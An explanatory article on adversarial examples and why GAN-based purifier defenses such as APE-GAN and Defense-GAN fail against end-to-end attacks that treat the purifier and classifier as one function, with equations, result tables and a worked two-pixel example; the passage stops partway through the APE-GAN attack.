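# Why GAN-based defenses fail when an attack targets the generator and the classifier together

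## Adversarial examples, GANs and what an attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. One family of defenses places a second model, called a purifier, in front of the classifier. The purifier rewrites every image to remove whatever an attacker added, and the classifier then labels the rewritten image. Defense-GAN and APE-GAN, two early purifiers, rely on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of neural network that produces realistic images. Both looked strong against attacks computed on the classifier alone, but much weaker once attackers treated the purifier and the classifier as a single function. The reasons involve how attackers search for harmful changes and which images a GAN can produce.

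### What counts as an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel in its valid range of 0 to 1. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Some adversarial examples also transferred, meaning they fooled networks they weren't built for. Examples built for one small network fooled a slightly smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples built for the smaller one fooled the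 larger 6.6% of the time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the definition in its usual form. Write c(x) for the label the classifier assigns to x, and c\*(x) for the true label. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

- the distance D(x, x′) is small, and
- c(x′) ≠ c\*(x).

The definition assumes that the small change doesn't alter the true label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires that a human annotator give x and x′ the same label while the classifier gives them different ones. Nobody can ask a human about every candidate image, so in practice a cap on the distance between x and x′ replaces the human judgment. The cap has to be fairly tight because, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov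 and colleagues, 2017) points out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray square.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The distinction matters most when a dataset has many similar classes, because an untargeted attack can then succeed by causing a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

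Three datasets account for most published results:

- MNIST: grayscale handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels (784 numbers per image), with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10: small color photographs, 32×32 pixels, in ten classes.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224×224 pixels with three color channels, each image holds 150,528 numbers.

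MNIST is by far the easiest of the three to defend, and success there has often failed to carry over to the other two.

### Measuring the size of a change

The two common distance measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in whichever norm the experimenters chose. The standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. On MNIST it is usually 0.3. This is much larger, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

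Euclidean lengths need more care because papers scale them differently. If each of n pixels changes by ε, the length of the change is ε√n, which grows with the size of the image. Some papers therefore report a figure per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues divide the length by √n, which gives the root-mean-square change. Athalye and colleagues, following earlier work, divide by n. In their MNIST experiments, an undefended classifier fails, on average, after a change of length 1.45. That length becomes 0.052 when divided by √n and 0.0019 when divided by n.

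Dividing by n overcorrects, since a uniform change of ε then yields ε/√n, which shrinks as images grow. The resulting figures are comparable within one dataset but not across datasets. They also look very small, but a normalized budget of 0.005 on MNIST is a Euclidean length of about 3.9, roughly enough to flip fifteen pixels from black to white.

### Following the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust them. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to alter the image so that the loss rises.

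*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score w·x, and each pixel value may change by at most ε. The score changes most when every value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. It then shifts by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε. Going from MNIST's 784 values to ImageNet's 150,528 multiplies the effect by 192, if the average magnitude of the weights stays the same. Deep networks are not linear, but they are close enough to linear over short distances for the argument to apply.

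The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this reasoning in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and y the true label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one standard network misclassify 89.4% of images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method for speed, and it often misses adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is that longer search. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the sign direction, moves back inside the budget if the step went outside it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns plain classifiers,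 whose gradients are informative, and does not cover defenses that hide or distort the gradient.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the problem around. Instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ).

Here δ is the change, and f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns the attacker's target label. The best version of f that Carlini and Wagner found uses the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, and subtracts the target label's score from the highest score among the other labels. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and changing the label, and a binary search finds a suitable value. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) +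 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimizes w. The attack became known for succeeding on 100% of images against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within the budget. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

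Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. The same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, so that their upper bounds are comparable. However, a standard suite is not tailored to the peculiarities of a particular defense, which matters a good deal for purifiers.

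The standard of comparison for every defense is adversarial training, which adds no purifier and instead trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The gain was narrower than it looked: Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with large budgets overfit to FGSM and have no robustness to PGD. They trained against PGD instead, and stated the goal as a min-max problem,

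min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and δ ranges over every change within the budget. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. The CIFAR-10 network that resulted had 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 87.3% clean accuracy. When Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference, this was one of only two whose claims they could not reduce.

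Adversarial training has improved a lot since then, though it still lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with conventionally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best conventional classifier. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at that budget average 12 points less clean accuracy than the best conventional model and 7.6 points less than a conventional model of the same or similar architecture. Other methods may now match adversarial training's robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomized network trained without it, but this was measured with a variant of AutoAttack for randomized models, so the figure is not directly comparable with 75.28%.

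### GANs and the data manifold

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator G takes a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Training alternates between the two, with the objective

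min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Updates to D increase this quantity by making D better at telling real images from generated ones, and updates to G decrease it by making the two harder to tell apart. Ideally, training ends with G reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly and D outputting ½ everywhere. After training, G alone generates a new image from each new z.

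The range of the generator is the set of all images it can produce. If z has 100 entries, those 100 numbers determine all 4,096 pixels of a 64×64 image, so the generator cannot produce most combinations of pixels. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that, for networks built from the usual layers, the range lies inside a countable union of surfaces whose dimension is at most that of z. When z has fewer entries than the image has pixels, the range has measure zero, so an image drawn at random from the whole pixel space has zero probability of being in it.

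Natural images also seem to form a thin set within the space of all possible images. An image with randomly chosen pixels looks like static, and practically never like a face or a digit. The manifold hypothesis holds that real images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in that space, called the data manifold. For example, one widely used test set contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels, but only three things vary between them: two coordinates of the camera position and the direction of the light. Nobody knows the true number of dimensions for natural photographs, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet has between 26 and 43, out of 150,528.

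These estimates are unreliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on the same 6,742 images of the digit 1. Researchers believe the dimension of these images is between 8 and 11, but the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. The word "manifold" is also imprecise here. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the estimated dimension differs from class to class, which fits a collection of separate surfaces better than a single one.

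A GAN purifier uses the generator's range as a stand-in for the data manifold, but the two sets differ. Arjovsky and Bottou show that two such thin surfaces almost never coincide over any substantial area, since the slightest random shift would separate them. In a supporting experiment, they trained a GAN until its samples looked very good, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell to nearly zero. A typical real image therefore has, at best, close neighbors in the range but no exact copy.

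### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker does with it

Papers classify attackers by their access to the system. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses the common terms black-box, gray-box and white-box. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters of the classifier or the defense, but can submit images and see the labels they receive. In the paper's experiments, this attacker starts with 150 real images, adds synthetic ones labeled by querying the target, and trains a substitute classifier on all of them. The attacker then creates adversarial examples against the substitute, hoping they will also fool the target. A gray-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defense except the parameters. A white-box attacker knows the parameters too.

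The term "white-box" doesn't specify what the attacker knows about a defense's random choices. Athalye and colleagues allow the attacker to know the distribution of those choices but not the values drawn for a given image. Samangouei and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker who has the random seed and so knows the values. Because authors use labels such as "white-box" inconsistently, Athalye and colleagues recommend listing what the attacker has: architecture, weights, training procedure, training data, randomness, and the ability to make queries.

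An attacker's level of access is separate from whether the attack takes the defense into account. An oblivious attack targets the classifier as if there were no purifier, while an adaptive attack is designed after the defense is complete and exploits knowledge of how it works. An attacker who has all the weights of both networks has white-box access, but running FGSM on the classifier alone is still an oblivious attack. An attack can also be adaptive with only query access, if the attacker tunes images against the responses of the whole system. A paper can therefore report "white-box" results without having tested its defense against an attacker who was trying to get past it.

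Oblivious attacks, which ignore the defense, sometimes succeed. Athalye and colleagues tested a detector of adversarial examples by attacking only the underlying classifier, optimizing for confident misclassifications. The detector classified 97% of the resulting images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. A defense that fails such a test needs no further examination, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness, because a real attacker can adapt to the defense. For a purifier, the natural adaptation is an end-to-end attack, which optimizes the image against the purifier and the classifier as one function.

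## How GAN purifiers work and why they looked secure

APE-GAN and Defense-GAN both place a generator between the image and the classifier. APE-GAN's generator takes the suspect image and outputs a cleaned copy in one pass. Defense-GAN's generator turns latent codes into images, as in an ordinary GAN, and the defense searches for the code whose image best matches the input. This search is a small optimization problem that must be solved again for every image, and the Defense-GAN paper predicted that it would stop attackers from computing useful gradients.

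### APE-GAN: cleaning an image in one pass

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, treated adversarial changes as a special kind of noise and borrowed their method from super-resolution, in which a network learns to turn a coarse picture into a sharp one. Their generator is a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarser grid of features and then expands it back to full size. It learns from pairs, each consisting of a clean image X and an adversarial version X′ of the same image. Its training loss is

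0.7 · ℓ_mse + 0.3 · ℓ_adv.

The first term, ℓ_mse, is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the cleaned image G(X′) and those of the original X. The second, ℓ_adv, is the sum of 1 − log D(G(X′)) over the training images, where D is a discriminator trained to distinguish originals from cleaned images. ℓ_adv falls as D assigns the cleaned images a higher probability of being originals.

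All the adversarial images used in training came from the single-step FGSM attack, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues then tested the purifier on FGSM and on attacks not used in training. The table gives some of the classifier's error rates, in percent, with and without APE-GAN in front of it. The ℓ0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changes as few pixels as possible, without limiting how much each one changes.

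| Input | MNIST: alone | MNIST: APE-GAN | CIFAR-10: alone | CIFAR-10: APE-GAN | ImageNet: alone | ImageNet: APE-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 22.9 | 24.0 |
| FGSM | 96.3 | 2.8 | 77.8 | 26.4 | 72.9 | 40.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 99.7 | 26.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ0 | 100.0 | 27.0 | 100.0 | 46.9 | 100.0 | 29.4 |

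These results are striking because the network was trained only on FGSM examples. On MNIST it defended better against the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack than against FGSM, even though Carlini-Wagner is much stronger against an undefended classifier. This is probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Shen and colleagues set its confidence margin to zero, so the resulting images were only just across the classifier's decision boundary, and almost any reconstruction could push them back. The adversarial images were fragile in general. The researchers had to store them as floating-point numbers because rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file "seriously degrades the quality".

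APE-GAN did worse on perturbations unlike those it was trained on. In addition to the ℓ0 results, its error rate on MNIST under FGSM rose from 2.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.3 to 21.0% at 0.4.

More importantly, every attack in the table was oblivious to the purifier. Shen and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the classifier alone and then passed them through APE-GAN. They called this a white-box setting because the attacker had full access to the classifier. But APE-GAN purifies an image in a single pass through a network, which is easy to differentiate, so an attacker can include it in the calculation. Carlini and Wagner did this with complete success in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

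### Defense-GAN: searching for the closest image

Samangouei and colleagues trained their generator on clean images only, so the defense doesn't depend on any particular attack. They used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose objective is based on a distance between the real and generated distributions and which is more stable to train. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN does the following:

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
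2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between the generated image and the input: z ← z − η∇‖G(z) − x‖², where η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z.
3. Keep the code z\* whose image G(z\*) ended up closest to x.
4. Give G(z\*) to the classifier and return its label.

The classifier never receives x. Ideally, steps 1 to 3 would find the projection of x, the closest image in the generator's range. No formula gives that image, and a descent can get stuck in one of the distance's many local minima, so the defense starts from several places. On clean MNIST images with L = 100, one classifier scored 70.4% with a single start and 98.1% with ten. The main experiments use L = 200 and R = 10. For that setting, *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) lists a step size of 10 and a momentum of 0.7, so each step also carries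 over part of the previous one.

The search is slow compared with a single pass through a network. With ten starts and 50 steps, it took 0.17 seconds per image on one graphics card of the time, and the time grows roughly in proportion to L.

Defense-GAN was attractive in practice because it works with any classifier, doesn't change the classifier's structure, and needs no adversarial examples for training. Samangouei and colleagues also expected it to resist white-box attacks better than MagNet, an earlier purifier that passes each image once through an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it).

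### Defense-GAN's reported results

The white-box experiments gave the attacker all the weights and even the random starting codes. The three attacks were FGSM with a budget of 0.3, a variant that takes a small random step first, and the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the paper's MNIST classifier A, which scores 99.7% on clean images.

| Attack | No defense | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
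| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 21.7 | 98.8 | 19.1 | 65.1 |
| FGSM after a random step | 17.9 | 98.8 | 17.1 | 77.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 14.1 | 98.9 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

With three other classifiers, Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST ranged from 91.6% to 98.9% across the same attacks.

Results on harder images were weaker. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing, accuracy under FGSM was 87.5% to 89.6% for three classifiers and 62.9% for the fourth, which reached only 74.7% on clean images. On celebrity photographs from CelebA, reduced to 64×64 pixels and classified by gender, accuracy was 91% to 93% under FGSM and 75% to 82% under Carlini-Wagner. The paper gives no results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

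Still, Defense-GAN appeared to have nearly solved the problem on MNIST. As late as 2025, a survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues described it as consistently effective against different attacks.

The comparison with the other defenses is less impressive than it looks. MagNet claimed robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know the purifier's parameters, so its failure here was unsurprising. The adversarial training used FGSM examples, and training on those gives no protection against stronger attacks.

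The Carlini-Wagner row has a more basic problem, because the attack failed on nearly 99% of images even though successful changes must exist for them. The attack has no budget, so it can make large changes where small ones fail, and a large enough change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7, which any working classifier will label 7. The attack ran for only 100 iterations with one fixed value of the constant c, and it left even the undefended classifier with 14.1% accuracy, although the same method normally succeeds on every image.

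### The security argument in five premises

Samangouei and colleagues do not set out their argument as a list, but it has five parts:

1. The range of the generator covers clean images, so for each clean image x some code z gives G(z) ≈ x.
2. Adversarial changes lie outside the range.
3. The search removes those changes, returning an image close to x when it receives x + δ.
4. The classifier labels the returned image correctly.
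5. An attacker cannot pass gradients through the search, and so cannot optimize an image against the whole pipeline.

If premises 1 to 4 held for every change within the budget, no attack could succeed, however good its gradients. Premise 5 matters only if the others hold for most changes but fail for some, because then it alone keeps an attacker from finding the exceptions. APE-GAN relies on premises much like 1 to 4 but has no equivalent of premise 5.

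**Does the range cover clean images?** This premise has a theorem behind it. In a paper on reconstructing images from a small number of measurements, Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that

E[ min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖ ] → 0 as t → ∞,

where G_t is the generator after t steps of training and the average runs over real images x. In words, the typical distance from a real image to the range shrinks to nothing. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity to represent the data, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that every update to the generator improves the objective. Kabkab and colleagues concede that these conditions "may be too strict in practice".

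The proof also assumes that generated images have a probability density over the whole pixel space. A generator with fewer latent dimensions than pixels has no such density, because its range has measure zero. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the kind of generator Defense-GAN uses, although the generator's range may still come close enough to real images for practical purposes.

On MNIST, the generator evidently reconstructs images well enough for classification, since a classifier still got 98.6% of clean digits right after projection with 200 search steps. The quality of the reconstructions is more doubtful on Fashion-MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues trained one copy of a classifier on original images and another on the generator's reconstructions, expecting the two to perform alike if the reconstructions were faithful. On clean Fashion-MNIST images with 200 steps, the copy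 trained on reconstructions scored 91.5% and the copy trained on originals scored 83.7%. This gap of nearly eight points suggests that the reconstructions differed from real images in ways that affected classification.

The paper's hypothesis is that adversarial noise "follows a different distribution than that of the GAN training examples". This is a special case of what *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) calls the on-manifold conjecture, that clean images lie on a low-dimensional surface and adversarial examples lie off it.

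Close to any one image, the range looks like a flat surface with about as many dimensions as the latent code (say, 100), compared with 784 for the whole space of MNIST images. Projecting a changed image onto this surface removes the part of the change that is perpendicular to it and keeps the part that runs along it. If the change points in a random direction, only about 100/784 of its squared length survives, or 36% of its length, which makes projection appealing as a defense against random noise. Its weakness is that an attacker can choose a change that runs along the surface, which survives projection intact. The hypothesis amounts to assuming that no small change of this kind alters the label, but Jalal and colleagues later found many that do.

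The evidence in the Defense-GAN paper comes from a detection experiment, which flagged an input as adversarial if its distance from its own reconstruction, ‖G(z\*) − x‖², exceeded a threshold. With many steps and starts, this separated FGSM images from clean ones well, so FGSM changes tend to move images away from the range. At very small budgets, however, it could not detect attacks without also flagging many clean images. FGSM is also a poor test of the hypothesis because it changes every pixel by the same amount, regardless of where the range lies.

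The Defense-GAN paper tested the premise that the search removes adversarial perturbations more thoroughly than its other premises, by varying the number of search steps. The figures below are the percent accuracy of an MNIST classifier behind Defense-GAN with ten random starts. The attack is black-box FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.3, computed on a substitute classifier.

| Search steps L | Clean images | Under attack |
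| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| 200 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| 400 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 800 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| 1,600 | 99.6 | 90.8 |

Accuracy on clean images keeps rising with L, while accuracy under attack peaks at around 400 steps and then falls. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to restore some of the adversarial noise. The search measures distance only to the image it receives, x + δ, so a better match to that image is not necessarily a better match to x. Part of the protection therefore comes from stopping the search before it finds the best match.

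The 2.5-point drop in accuracy under attack between 400 and 1,600 steps counts against the premise that adversarial changes lie outside the generator's range. If a change had no component along the range, the closest generated image would be the clean one, and further steps could only help. The drop is several times the reported spread between runs and suggests that the generator can reproduce part of the change, even though the attack was not designed to stay within the range. The pattern is less clear on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy under attack was 51.3% at 400 steps, 55.2% at 800 and 53.4% at 1,600, and the difference between the last two is within the noise.

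The paper acknowledges that this trade-off may also make the best values of L and R hard to find without knowing the attack. Yet a main selling point of the defense was that it assumed nothing about the attack.

The defense also depends on the classifier labeling the purified image correctly. The high accuracies on MNIST support this premise for the attacks tested, but can't establish it for other changes. An image in the generator's range may look like a good 4 and still be misclassified, because the classifier has errors of its own and projection doesn't correct them.

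The paper's Appendix B presents the case that an attacker cannot pass gradients through the search for z\*. It describes the generator and classifier together as "one, combined, feedforward network", through which gradients pass easily from the classifier's output back to the latent code. The difficulty lies entirely in the search, because an attacker needs to know how z\* changes when a pixel of x changes, and z\* is the result of L successive steps, each of which depends on the one before.

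Leave out momentum and consider a single start. Write J_t for the derivative of the code after t steps with respect to the input image. Differentiating the update rule gives

J_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) J_t + 2η G′(z_t)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z, and G′ is the derivative of the generator. Each step multiplies everything accumulated so far by a new matrix and then adds a new term. After 200 steps, the earliest terms have passed through almost 200 matrices. If each one shrinks a term by 10%, less than a billionth of it is left. If each one stretches it by 10%, it grows by a factor of about 190 million. Using several starts adds another complication, because a slight change to x can alter which start wins, and z\* then jumps to a different place. The appendix concludes: "This computation gets increasingly prohibitive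 for large L."

This argument is about how much computation one method of finding the gradient takes. It isn't evidence that adversarial examples for the pipeline are rare, or that an attacker couldn't estimate the gradient with less computation. BPDA does this by substituting a simple function for the search on the backward pass.

As experimental evidence that a longer search makes the defense more robust to gradient attacks, Samangouei and colleagues point out that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM was 98.8% with 200 steps but 94.7% with 25. But a shorter search also produces worse reconstructions. In the table above, cutting the search from 200 steps to 25 lowered a different MNIST classifier's accuracy on clean images by 5.9 points, so poor reconstruction could explain the whole difference under attack.

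The paper's other results suggest that the white-box attacks were not working. The next table compares classifier A's accuracy, in percent, under white-box and black-box FGSM, both with a budget of 0.3. The black-box column gives the range over two substitute classifiers.

| Dataset and defense | White-box | Black-box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, none | 21.7 | 54.3 to 63.4 |
| MNIST, Defense-GAN | 98.8 | 91.4 to 93.1 |
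| Fashion-MNIST, none | 10.2 | 36.5 to 51.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | 87.9 | 47.9 to 58.6 |

Without a defense, a white-box attacker, who knows the weights, does far more damage than a black-box attacker, who doesn't, as expected. With Defense-GAN the order reverses, and on Fashion-MNIST the black-box attacker does 29 to 40 points more damage. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the low black-box scores on Fashion-MNIST to the large perturbation budget, which makes the clothes hard to recognize even for people. But the white-box attack had the same budget and left 87.9% of the images correctly classified.

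An attacker with full access can also run the black-box attack, so Defense-GAN's true white-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at this budget was at most about 48%. Higher measured accuracy under white-box attacks than under black-box attacks is a typical symptom of gradient masking, in which a defense looks robust because its gradients are missing or misleading, even though adversarial examples still exist.

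## Attacking the generator and the classifier as one function

A purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier: an image goes in and a label comes out. Write g for the purifier and f for the classifier. An end-to-end attack on an image x with true label y searches for a change δ that solves

max over δ of L(f(g(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and ε the perturbation budget. The oblivious attacks that Shen and colleagues ran on APE-GAN used f(x + δ) instead. Nothing in that search favors changes that survive purification, so its failure doesn't show that such changes are rare.

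### The gradient of the pipeline

To run an end-to-end attack, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole pipeline with respect to the input pixels. The chain rule gives it:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

J_g(x) is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output pixel i changes as input pixel j changes.

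The gradient of the combined function differs from the oblivious gradient, ∇ₓL(f(x), y), in two ways. First, it uses the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which is the image the classifier receives. Second, it multiplies that gradient by J_gᵀ, which converts it into a gradient with respect to the original pixels. The product is zero along directions of change that g discards and large along those it amplifies, so the attack ignores the discarded directions and concentrates on the amplified ones.

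For an MNIST image, the full Jacobian has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, but an attacker doesn't need to compute it in full. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by J_gᵀ one layer at a time. With a one-pass purifier such as APE-GAN, this adds one forward and one backward pass through g to each attack step. Existing attacks need no redesign. PGD follows the new gradient, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses the classifier's scores for g(x) instead of its scores for x. Defense-GAN's search doesn't yield a usable Jacobian as easily, so attacks on it need a substitute.

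An attacker who doesn't have g can train a similar purifier, ĝ, and attack that. In each row below, the attacker submits the final image to the real pipeline, f(g(x)).

| Attack | Function used to build the image | What the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | f(x) | The classifier |
| Transferred from a copy | f(ĝ(x)) | The classifier and the purifier's training recipe |
| End-to-end | f(g(x)) | Both networks |

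An oblivious attack is also a transfer attack, with the bare classifier as the source and the pipeline as the target. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) classifies it this way and ranks it as the weakest of the attacks it tests.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, whose values can be negative to keep the arithmetic simple. The classifier computes the score 4a + 3b and gives the correct label if it is above zero. The clean image is (1, 0), with a score of 4. The purifier keeps a and sets b to 0, so it does not change the clean image.

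The smallest attack that fools the classifier alone moves the image directly opposite to the weight vector (4, 3), which has length 5. The score has to fall by 4, which takes a change of length 4/5 = 0.8. The new image is (0.36, −0.48), with a score of exactly zero, and any further move in that direction changes the label. The purifier turns this image into (0.36, 0), whose score is 1.44, so the label is correct again and a tester who tried only this attack would record a successful defense.

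For the end-to-end attack, the Jacobian has a 1 for pixel a and a 0 for pixel b, so the chain rule turns the gradient (4, 3) into (4, 0). The pipeline's score is 4a. The attacker lowers a from 1 to 0, a change of length 1.0, which the purifier does not remove. The purifier has increased the change the attacker needs by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1.0. It protects this image only against budgets in that range, because the image was already safe below 0.8 and the attack still works above 1.0.

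More generally, take a linear score w·x and a purifier P that projects images perpendicularly onto a flat surface containing the clean image. The purifier multiplies the cost of an attack by

‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖,

which is 5/4 in the example. The gain is large when w is nearly perpendicular to the surface, meaning that the classifier responds mostly to things the purifier throws away. With a score of 4a + 30b, for instance, the attack on the classifier alone costs only 0.13, while the end-to-end attack still costs 1.0. That is nearly an eightfold gain, but only because the classifier was so fragile to begin with.

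For real networks, which aren't linear, the corresponding requirement is that J_gᵀ∇L be much smaller than ∇L at every point the attacker can reach within the budget, not only at the clean images. The difference in size also must not be a result of gradient masking.

A purifier can also make the classifier easier to attack than it was with no defense. Like the purifier above, g(a, b) = (a − 2b, 0) leaves the clean image unchanged and always returns an image with b = 0. Given the oblivious attack's image, (0.36, −0.48), it returns (1.32, 0), which scores 5.28, higher than the clean image. By the oblivious test, this is the better purifier. But the pipeline's score is now 4a − 8b, and the attacker can bring it to zero by moving to (0.8, 0.4), a change of length 0.45, compared with 0.8 for the undefended classifier.

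Both patterns occur in real networks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a defense that keeps only the directions in which MNIST images vary most. With a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, keeping 25 of the 784 directions made attacks nearly three times as hard. The defended network was still easier to attack than almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network. When they trained a convolutional network on images projected in the same way, it was no more robust than before. Much as in the example with the score 4a + 30b, the projection mainly helped a classifier that was fragile to start with.

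Three years before APE-GAN, Gu and Rigazio (2014) found in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* that adding a purifier can make a classifier easier to fool. They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. On attacks computed without the autoencoder, it cut error rates from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%. They then joined the autoencoder to the classifier and attacked the combined network, which took less distortion to fool than the classifier alone. On their per-pixel measure, the average distortion needed fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for a small fully connected classifier and from 0.095 to 0.038 for a convolutional one. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder, which had learned nothing about the classification task, introduced "blind-spots" of its own. They also pointed out that an attacker can always backpropagate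 through a pre-processing step, though this turned out to be harder for some purifiers than for others.

### APE-GAN under an end-to-end attack

Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN almost in passing. They had set out to attack MagNet, noticed that APE-GAN was similar, and tested it as well, using its developers' published code. Their existing ℓ2 attack needed one alteration, which was to put the generator G inside the loss:

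ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(G(x′))ᵢ − Z(G(x′))ₜ, 0 ).

Here t is the target label and Z gives the classifier's raw scores, which now come from the purified image.

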